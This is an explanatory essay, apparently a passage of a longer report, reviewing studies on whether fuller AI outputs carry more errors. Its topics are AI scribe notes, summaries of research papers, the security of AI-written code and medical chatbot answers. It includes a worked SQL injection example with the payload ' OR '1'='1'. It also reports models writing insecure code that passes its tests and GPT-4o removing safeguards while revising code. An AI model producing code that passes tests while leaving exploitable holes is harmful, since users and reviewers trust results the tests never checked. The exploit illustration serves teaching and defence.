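Some of the most careful error counts come from medicine, where companies sell *AI scribes* that listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of medical consultations, mostly mock primary-care appointments. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each and recruited 50 doctors, assigning two to compare each note with its transcript. The doctors labelled a sentence in the note a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript an omission if the note left it out. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

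The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They judged 44% of the hallucinations major, against 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to affect care, which is right when comparing one hallucination with one omission. But omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, or about 64 and 19 per 100 notes.

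These totals combine very different set-ups. One experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Changes between experiments are more useful for judging whether fuller notes contain more inventions:

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 to 8: more detailed template and style rules | 4 → 1 (major only) | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Experiment 3 to 5: extract a list of facts before writing | 9 → 54 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
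| Experiment 6 to 11: better rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

In all three comparisons, omissions and hallucinations rose or fell together. Extracting the facts first, which might be expected to reduce omissions, increased both. The successful changes told the model what a good note contains. The rules in Experiment 8, for instance, required every important negative finding (such as the absence of fever), a dose and frequency for each medicine, and the status "unknown" where the transcript didn't give one.

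In one comparison, the prompt in Experiment 8 produced fewer major and minor omissions than the original prompt in Experiment 1 but slightly more hallucinations, though most of the additional ones were minor. With 25 notes per experiment, a difference of a few hallucinations could easily be chance. Clinicians wrote notes from the same transcripts, and theirs had fewer omissions than the model's but slightly more hallucinations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts, so they had an interest in showing that prompt changes could make the notes safe.

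A small 2024 study of intensive-care records, *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, found a clearer link between completeness and hallucination. Of the three systems tested, GPT-4 wrote the most comprehensive summaries and was the only one to hallucinate. The researchers say ChatGPT and Llama 2 did not hallucinate because they made fewer factual statements. GPT-4 made only four hallucinations, all of minor clinical significance, so its extra content may well have been worth having.

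AI summaries can also come close to physicians' summaries on completeness while falling further behind on safety. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared the two for patients handed off from the emergency department. On a five-point scale, the AI summaries scored 0.16 points lower on completeness (4.00 against 4.16), 0.38 lower on correctness and 0.44 lower on patient safety. Someone looking only at completeness would have underestimated the difference in safety.

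More recent studies of AI scribes count omissions and inventions separately. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians reviewed 356 drafts for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) relied on doctors auditing their own notes. Omissions and inventions were both infrequent in those notes, and according to the paper, omissions are the most common error across other studies.

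By contrast, errors of commission outnumbered omissions when *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) gave a scribe video as well as sound in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The video reduced omissions. The vision-enabled scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, with 36 errors of commission and 10 omissions. In one case it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A completeness check that tested only whether the allergy field was filled in would have passed that note.

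These studies are difficult to compare. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for such research, published hallucination rates in medical summarization range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Without that analysis, a lower error count could hide a shift towards more dangerous errors.

### Claims that outgrow the study

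Some errors in summaries come from saying too little. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract reported that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for youths with the disease, leaving out the limits that made the finding accurate.

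Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models and collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three signs of a broader conclusion: a statement about a whole group instead of the people studied, a change from past to present tense, and a recommendation for action. The share of medical texts with at least one of these was:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
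|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Newer models tended to generalize more. The most controlled comparison is between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested at the same model size, with the same access method and settings. The share of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 51% to 89%. Comparisons between older and newer GPT models are weaker because the older ones ran with a fixed level of randomness, while the newer ones ran on the ChatGPT website, where that level is unknown. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower with randomness at its minimum than at a common higher setting. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest GPT model tested, was an exception to the trend, at 41%.

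Claude did best overall, and none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But its raw figures rose with each version, from 19% for Claude 2 to 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the models available now.

Every model in the table except Claude drew broad conclusions more often when told not to introduce inaccuracies. Overall, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26 times). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make it more likely to produce them, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The note-writing experiments offer a loose parallel. The Experiment 3 prompt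 included a line telling GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death", and the more successful Experiment 8 prompt dropped it. The two prompts also differed in many other ways, so the line may have made no difference.

The overgeneralization measure also counts changes that many readers would not consider errors. For example, if an abstract says that surgery "was associated" with less cancer and the summary says that it "is associated", the summary counts as broader. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims went beyond the original text, not whether the broader claims were justified. They also did not score completeness, so the study cannot show whether the newer models included more of each paper's findings while broadening its conclusions.

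Writers can summarize a study without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries.

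## Has AI-written code become safer as more of it works?

Until early 2026, AI models became much better at writing code that works, but not much better at avoiding security flaws. Newer models have improved at both. But because they complete more tasks, they can produce more insecure programs that pass their tests, even when a larger share of their working programs is secure.

Coding benchmarks usually report *pass@1*, the share of tasks for which a model's first solution passes a set of tests. Pass@1 is a coverage metric. The matching harm metric is the rate of exploitable flaws, which are mistakes that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a system.

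### Passing the tests with a hole in the code

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that looks up a customer by name. The model writes this in Python:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The developer's test looks up "Alice" and checks that Alice's record comes back, which it does. But the function pastes whatever the user types into a command in SQL, the language for querying databases. If someone types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the command becomes:

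```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the database returns every customer's record. This attack is called *SQL injection*. A safe version sends the name separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
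```

Both versions pass the test and count equally towards pass@1. The test uses a name the developer expected, but an attacker can type anything.

That one test also runs every line of the unsafe function, which gives it 100% *test coverage*, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. High test coverage can miss ordinary bugs too. For example, a function meant to take a percentage off a price might subtract the percentage as a plain number. A test with a price of 100 and a discount of 10% would cover the whole function and pass, because both calculations give 90. With a price of 200, the function would return 190 instead of 180. A model that writes tests by reading the faulty code might record 190 as the right answer, and the test would then fail only when someone fixed the bug. Asking a model for higher test coverage can therefore produce tests that run more lines without catching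 more bugs. Planting known bugs and counting how many the tests catch is a better check.

### Veracode's flat average

The best-known evidence that security has stalled comes from Veracode, which sells security tools. It has tested more than 100 models on the same 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws. The flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, *cross-site scripting* (which lets an attacker's code run in other visitors' browsers) and *log injection* (which lets an attacker write false entries in a program's log).

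Each task is a function with a gap and a comment describing what the missing code should do. There is at least one safe way and one unsafe way to fill the gap, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode checks the result with its own *static analysis* tool, which looks for flaws in code without running it.

According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the share of answers with correct syntax has risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023, while the security pass rate has stayed between 45% and 55%. The average security pass rate was 55% in Veracode's first report and 56% in its July 2026 *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), by which time nearly all the code compiled.

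The number of flaws can change even when the security pass rate stays flat. Veracode runs its security analysis only on code that compiles. If its pass rate covers only that code, a model whose code compiles twice as often at the same pass rate produces twice as many unsafe functions, along with twice as many safe ones.

Compiling also doesn't show that code works. The unsafe lookup function above would compile even if it returned the wrong customer. Veracode concludes that "functional correctness is not a proxy for security", but it didn't test whether the code worked. It did check a small sample by hand for code that was safe only because it failed to do its job, and found this extremely rare.

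The choice of flaws also helps keep the average flat. Across all the models, the pass rate was 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A model that got every cryptography and SQL injection task right, and was average on the other two, would score only 57%.

Veracode says the last two are harder because the programmer has to know which data comes from users, and a model completing a single function doesn't have that information. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve. But a human who saw only that function would often have the same problem, so the tasks are weak evidence of what a model could do given the whole program.

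Some models have done better even on these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68% in July 2026, so it must have passed at least 14 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. Six of the eleven models in that round scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% in an earlier round. Across the whole series, models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. Model size made almost no difference.

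Java had the lowest average, at 30%, but was the only language with a clear upward trend. Veracode suggests Java may just be catching up with the other languages.

The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode has a commercial interest in the problem and that the tests used models on their own, without the agent software, automatic checks or human review that a company might add. The 44% failure rate therefore measures how often models write these flaws when nobody mentions security, and some of those flaws would never reach users.

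### Attacking the code instead of scanning it

Static analysis tools can raise false alarms or miss real flaws. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *BaxBench* by attacking the programs that models wrote. They gave models 392 tasks that involved writing a *backend*, the part of an application that runs on a server. They tested whether each program worked, then tried to break into it with real exploits.

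The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. This is stronger evidence than Veracode's that working code is often unsafe. But it covers only models from early 2025, so it can't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since.

Most professional programming involves changing an existing program, often with an *agent*, a model that can read files, edit them and run tests by itself. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents on this work. They searched the history of open-source Python projects for changes that had fixed a security flaw. For each one, they took the version before the fix and deleted the flawed feature. A model then wrote a request that described what the feature should do without mentioning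 the flaw.

The agent has to rebuild the feature inside the project, which averages about 236,000 lines of code. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the security fix check whether the flaw is gone. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the security tests by hand and rewrote those that would have rejected a safe solution only because it differed from the original fix.

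Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a program called SWE-agent, produced working code more often than any other agent. It produced a working feature in 57.0% of the 186 tasks, but a working and secure one in only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. In one case, the agent rewrote a password check for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The new function accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but it returned immediately when there was no usable password to check. An attacker could use the difference in response time to learn which usernames exist.

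The 79% figure doesn't apply to code in general. Every task in SusVibes is one where a human programmer originally made the security mistake, so the original programmers would have scored zero. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models, as here with two versions of Google's Gemini:

| Agent program | Works, Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | Works and secure | Works but flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.3% → 37.1% | 6.5% → 12.9% | 11.8% → 24.2% |
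| OpenHands | 19.9% → 50.5% | 8.1% → 10.8% | 11.8% → 39.7% |
| Claude Code | 12.9% → 34.9% | 3.8% → 6.5% | 9.1% → 28.4% |

In all three programs, Gemini 3 Pro completed at least twice as many tasks and left at least twice as many flawed features. With OpenHands, it gained 31 points in working code, and 28 of those points came from code that was flawed.

One possible explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro solved harder tasks, which were also harder to solve securely. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues compared models only on tasks that all four models in the study had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks in each agent program, so the comparisons use very few tasks, and with SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro was more secure. The results are good evidence that security didn't keep up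 with functionality, but they only weakly support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro wrote less secure code for the same task.

### Newer agents improve

Endor Labs, another company that sells security tools, has continued the SusVibes tests on newer models with an extended set of 200 tasks. It excludes tasks whose security tests are too strict, which leaves 179, judging by the published counts. It gives no credit for solutions that an agent looked up or recalled from training. The results below are for Anthropic's models in Claude Code. They come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, except for the last three, which come from Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

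| Model | Works | Works and secure | Works but flawed | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 60% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 41% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41% | 44% |
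| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 50% | 43% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the share of tasks with working code rose by 33 percentage points, but the share with code that both worked and was secure rose by less than 5. Most of the additional working code was insecure.

Opus 5 broke that pattern. It completed exactly as many tasks as Opus 4.8, but more than twice as many of its solutions were secure. This is the clearest evidence that security can improve, and both models were given the same tasks, so the gain can't have come from easier work.

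Fable 5.1 is harder to judge because it produced nearly twice as many secure features as Fable 5.0, but also more working features with security flaws. A larger share of its working code was secure (43% against 32%), but it completed so many more tasks that the number of flawed features still rose. A company that accepts any code that passes its tests would get both more working features and more security holes from Fable 5.1.

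*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest entry, GPT-6 Astra, produced working code on 82.1% of tasks, up from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Code that was both working and secure rose from 20.1% to 34.1% of tasks, so the share with working but insecure code stayed at about 48% instead of rising. Haynes also estimates that reviewing all 156 of Fable 5.1's working solutions, which is the only way to find the 67 that are secure, would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to generate them.

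Some of Fable 5.1's successes are also relevant to Veracode's claim that models can't follow data across a program. In Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices, the original code let anyone on the network read an error log without logging in. The agent read the files that handled web requests, noticed that one kind of page skipped the login check, and used a different kind. Compagna found no sign that it had copied the fix. In another task, it prevented a form of cross-site scripting that every other agent had missed.

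How well code works is still a poor guide to how secure it is. In the agent program Cursor, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both produced working code for 84.9% of tasks, but GPT-5.5's code was secure in 24.0% of tasks and Opus 4.6's in 11.2%.

The choice of agent program can affect scores as much as a new model. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reports that the model tested above as Fable 5.0 produced secure code in 29% of tasks when it ran in Cursor, about 9 points more than in Claude Code. Endor Labs advises treating scores as uncertain by 2 to 3 points, more than the gap between some neighbouring models. The gains of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 over the models from early 2026 are far too large for that uncertainty to explain.

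The ranking also depends on whether remembered solutions count. If Endor Labs had counted them, Opus 5 would have beaten Fable 5.1 on security, by 46.4% to 41.3%. Scores in early announcements can also be too high. In April, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had become the first model to pass 20% on security, but the later leaderboard lists it at 16.8% in Claude Code and 18.4% in Cursor.

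### More code, more places for flaws

Better programs can have more flaws partly because they are often longer. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models solve 4,442 Java tasks and checked all the code with a static analysis tool made by their employer, Sonar. They measured pass@1 on two of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Security flaws | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
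|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 141 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 116 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 112 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 123 | 0.62 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 67 | 0.56 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the fewest security flaws per line but the most in total. It wrote three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks, with about twice as many security flaws. If both programs do the same job, the total is the better measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one flaw, however much safe code surrounds it. But some of the extra code may have been useful, since Sabra and colleagues suggest it was written to handle more unusual cases.

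The two Claude models are successive versions. The newer one passed more tests but had 22% more security flaws. The total number of bugs rose by only a fifth, while bugs in the most serious category rose from about 25 to 58, so counting all bugs equally would have understated the change.

Sabra and colleagues conclude that a model's pass rate has no direct correlation with the quality and security of its code. However, their main measure, issues per passing task, tends to rise with the pass rate, from 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B to 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4. The correlation is 0.78, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

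The measure is also less relevant to security than it sounds, because only about 2% of the issues were security flaws. At least nine in ten were "code smells", such as unused code that makes a program harder to maintain. The published figures match the number of issues in all the answers, including those that failed their tests, divided by the estimated number of passing answers, so they don't show how many issues the passing code contained.

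### Revising the same code again and again

Developers often ask a model to improve code that it has already written. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what happens when nobody checks the code in between. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed several security checks, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row. They repeated this with four kinds of request:

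| Request | Security flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The code averaged 2.1 flaws after the early revisions and 6.2 in the last three rounds. One sequence began with a database function that was safe from SQL injection. By the second round, GPT-4o had removed the protection while simplifying the code, and by the fourth it was pasting text into SQL commands, as in the customer example above.

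Requests for new features led to the most flaws, which fits the idea that each addition creates new places for mistakes. More complex code also tended to have more flaws. Requests for speed caused fewer flaws overall but more critical ones. For instance, GPT-4o sped up a memory function by removing the checks that stopped it from writing outside its allotted space.

The experiment started with code that had no known flaws, so the first change in the count could only be an increase, which made some deterioration almost inevitable. Starting with flawed code might have produced a different result. Shukla and colleagues also recorded whether the revised code still worked, but they give no pass rates, so the experiment can't show how much function, if any, the code gained along with the extra flaws. It also tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

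*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by Elgedawy and colleagues that did test whether the code worked. After requests for revisions, every coding platform they tested produced working code for every task, but the number of vulnerabilities did not fall consistently. Those platforms include software around the model, so the comparison can't separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

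### Asking for secure code

In the revision experiment, asking for security led to about a quarter as many flaws as asking for features. But only 27% of the security revisions reduced the number of flaws in the code, and most of those came in the first three rounds. Later revisions often added layers of encryption or checking that introduced new mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues tested SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes, using more specific security instructions than the general reminder in their ordinary prompt. In one variation, the agent first chose the likely risks from a list of flaw types. In another, the prompt named the type of flaw the task was designed to test.

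| Instruction | Works | Works and secure | Works but flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| Agent chooses likely risks | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Prompt names the flaw type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% |

Both instructions reduced the number of flawed features. When the agent chose the risks itself, the share of tasks with working but flawed code fell by almost 10 points. But the share with working, secure code rose by less than 3 points, or about five tasks, because the agent also failed to make the feature work more often. Some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working when the agent concentrated on security.

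Naming the flaw reduced functionality less, but most of the working code was still unsafe. When the agent listed the risks itself, it chose about seven flaw types per task. Even for the working solutions that turned out to be insecure, its lists included 56% of the relevant types, so it often wrote flaws it had already identified as risks.

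## Do more complete medical answers contain fewer dangerous errors?

In OpenAI's own tests, its models' medical answers have become more complete and less often dangerous since GPT-4o. Independent doctors have still found unsafe advice in chatbots' answers, but each of their studies tested one set of models at one time, so these studies can't confirm or refute that trend. In an earlier Google study, more complete answers contained slightly more incorrect content, but the clinicians who rated them thought they were much safer.

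### Med-PaLM's gaps and mistakes

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, started with Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model. It correctly answered 67.6% of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 percentage points above the previous record, but its written answers to the public's health questions had serious gaps. The researchers then adapted the model to medicine, using a few example answers that clinicians had helped choose, and called the result Med-PaLM.

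The study compared the two models on 140 health questions from the public, which a panel of clinicians also answered. A second panel of nine clinicians rated all three sets of answers without knowing the source of each.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
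| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Med-PaLM's omissions fell by two-thirds while incorrect content became slightly more common, so completeness and harm diverge if harm is measured by incorrect content. They do not diverge if it is measured by the clinicians' estimate of possible harm, which also improved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM had learned to write more detailed answers, which left out less but had more room for mistakes. The rise in incorrect content is only three or four answers out of 140, so it could easily be chance, whereas the fall in omissions is about 45 answers.

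Incorrect content can explain only part of the harm the clinicians expected. They thought 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, but found incorrect or inappropriate content in only 16.1%. So at least 13.6% of its answers, nearly half of the potentially harmful ones, had no such content and were probably dangerous because of what they left out. The clinicians also saw no potential harm in at least two-thirds of the Med-PaLM answers that had incorrect content.

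It's debatable how much weight to give the harm ratings. Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect content 13 times as often as the clinicians' answers, yet the two sets had almost the same harm rating. Most of Med-PaLM's mistakes may have been trivial, or the raters may have underestimated the harm they could cause. Only one clinician rated each answer, and had to imagine what a reader might do with it. Singhal and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective estimates.

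### How HealthBench adds up points

Panels of clinicians are too slow and expensive to rate every new model. In OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, doctors instead write the marking scheme and a model applies it. OpenAI built the benchmark with 250 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal, who also led the Med-PaLM study, reports about 49,000 criteria. That is roughly ten for each of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations.

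Each criterion concerns one of five qualities: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context, and following instructions. Desirable content earns points and undesirable content loses them. The score for one answer is:

score = (points earned − points lost) ÷ all the positive points available

The benchmark score is the average across conversations, with a negative average counted as zero. GPT-4o's score of 0.0 on a harder subset may therefore mean that its actual average was negative.

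Suppose a parent says that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. An invented rubric might look like this:

- tells the parent to get emergency care now: +10
- explains that fever is more dangerous in the first three months: +5
- asks about the baby's feeding and breathing: +5
- advises giving the baby water: −8

An answer that only tells the parent to get emergency care scores 10/20, or 50%. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends water, which can kill a young baby, scores 12/20, or 60%. If the second answer recommended aspirin instead of water, it would score 100%, because the rubric has no criterion for aspirin.

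Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that HealthBench penalizes only the unsafe advice that clinicians wrote down in advance, while the ways to give bad medical advice are essentially limitless. A broad criterion against inaccurate advice would catch the aspirin if the judge recognized the danger. Planting errors in finished answers is one way to measure how much the rubrics miss.

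### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published HealthBench scores and error rates for several of its models. The *Consensus* score uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. The hallucination rate comes from difficult conversations, and the urgent-error rate measures failures to inform the user properly when the stakes may be high.

| Model | Full score | Consensus score | Hallucinations | Urgent errors |
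|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| o1 | 41.8 | 91.5 | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-5-main | 54.3 | 94.3 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 67.2 | 95.7 | 1.6% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's results, the full score more than doubled from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, and the shortfall from a perfect Consensus score fell from 11.3 points to 4.3. Error rates fell even more sharply, by a factor of ten for hallucinations and about fifty for urgent errors. Failures to allow for local conditions, such as which diseases are common or what care is available, fell from 13.7% to zero.

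Some of these failures are omissions, such as not telling someone to go to hospital, so the Consensus score and the urgent-error rate partly measure completeness. The hallucination rate is a better harm metric here because adding true statements doesn't remove a false one. The drop in that rate is the strongest evidence in these figures that medical answers can become more complete and more accurate at the same time.

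The improvement was not steady, though. From o1 to o3, the full score rose by 18 points and urgent errors fell from 18.5% to 3.4%, but hallucinations rose from 11.1% to 12.9%. That rise is small enough to be noise, although the same two models' hallucination rates differed widely on PersonQA.

Gpt-5-main scored lower than o3 overall but hallucinated less than a third as often. OpenAI says in the system card that reducing hallucinations was one of its focuses in training GPT-5. Evidently, a developer can reduce errors by working on them directly, without first raising coverage.

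OpenAI wrote the benchmark, chose the subsets and graded its own models. The error rates also depend on what the physicians thought to check, so the rates may not include the kind of unlisted mistake that worries Draelos and colleagues.

### HealthBench scores in 2026

More recent HealthBench scores are on a different scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company updated its implementation of the benchmark, adjusted the scores for answer length and recalculated those of some earlier models. So GPT-6 Astra's full score of 58.3 does not show a decline from gpt-5-thinking's 67.2. The table below uses the new scale and adds HealthBench Professional, a companion test built around clinicians' uses of AI.

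| Model | Full score | Consensus score | Professional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 55.0 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-6 Astra, the Professional score nearly doubled while the Consensus score rose by less than one point. Because the Consensus score is already above 94, its small rise is weak evidence that safety has stalled, with models covering more of what clinicians want but still failing the same basic checks. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", at which the remaining differences between leading models are a poor guide to their quality.

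Separate tests of factual errors are more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower factual error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The reduction was similar on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions, though OpenAI doesn't report the medical results separately. GPT-5.5 Instant had made significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant in the same kind of test.

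GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote shorter HealthBench answers than GPT-5.5 Instant, averaging 1,514 characters instead of 1,922. Its full score was higher even without the adjustment for length, so it covered more of the rubric in less space. Its improvement therefore came without the extra length that may explain Med-PaLM's mistakes.

The same release did worse on a safety test using simulated conversations about self-harm, where GPT-5.6 Sol gave significantly fewer responses that complied with OpenAI's safety policy than GPT-5.5 Instant did. OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. GPT-6 Astra later did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this kind of test. An overall health score can hide such a setback because gains on ordinary medical questions may outweigh losses in rarer, more dangerous conversations.

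### What doctors found in everyday answers

Draelos and colleagues asked doctors to look for unsafe advice in chatbots' answers. The researchers collected 222 questions that patients might type into a search engine, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Of these, 91 came from a collection that Singhal and colleagues created for the Med-PaLM study. In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues put each question to the public versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama, with no extra instructions.

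One physician in a suitable field rated all four answers to each question without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. An answer was "problematic" if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply, and "unsafe" if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

All four chatbots left out important information at about the same rate, in 18% to 22% of their answers. But 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers and 13.1% of Llama's were unsafe, compared with 5.0% of Claude's. Someone comparing the chatbots on omissions alone could not have told that Claude was safer. Judging by what the doctors found missing, Claude's advantage also didn't come from saying less.

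Several of the dangerous answers gave advice that suits some patients but left out the exceptions. For example, GPT-4o recommended giving a constipated baby water or diluted fruit juice, which is unsafe in the first six months. Adding an age limit would have made the answer more complete and less dangerous. Other answers contained errors that needed to be removed or replaced. Gemini said that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants.

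The doctors set a demanding standard. One objected to the suggestion that people with high blood pressure eat more potassium-rich foods, because this can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. That is a real risk, but another doctor might have considered the answer acceptable as general advice. Only one doctor rated each answer, so the study can't show how often doctors would disagree.

The study by Draelos and colleagues also has no human comparison. They expect doctors to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, since doctors can ask questions and check a patient's records. When clinicians in the Med-PaLM study answered written questions without those advantages, raters thought 5.7% of the answers could lead to harm. The two rates come from different panels and definitions, so they may be close by coincidence. Still, some of the danger probably comes from answering a one-line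 question without knowing anything else about the patient, whether a chatbot or a doctor writes the answer.

### Sending patients to the right place

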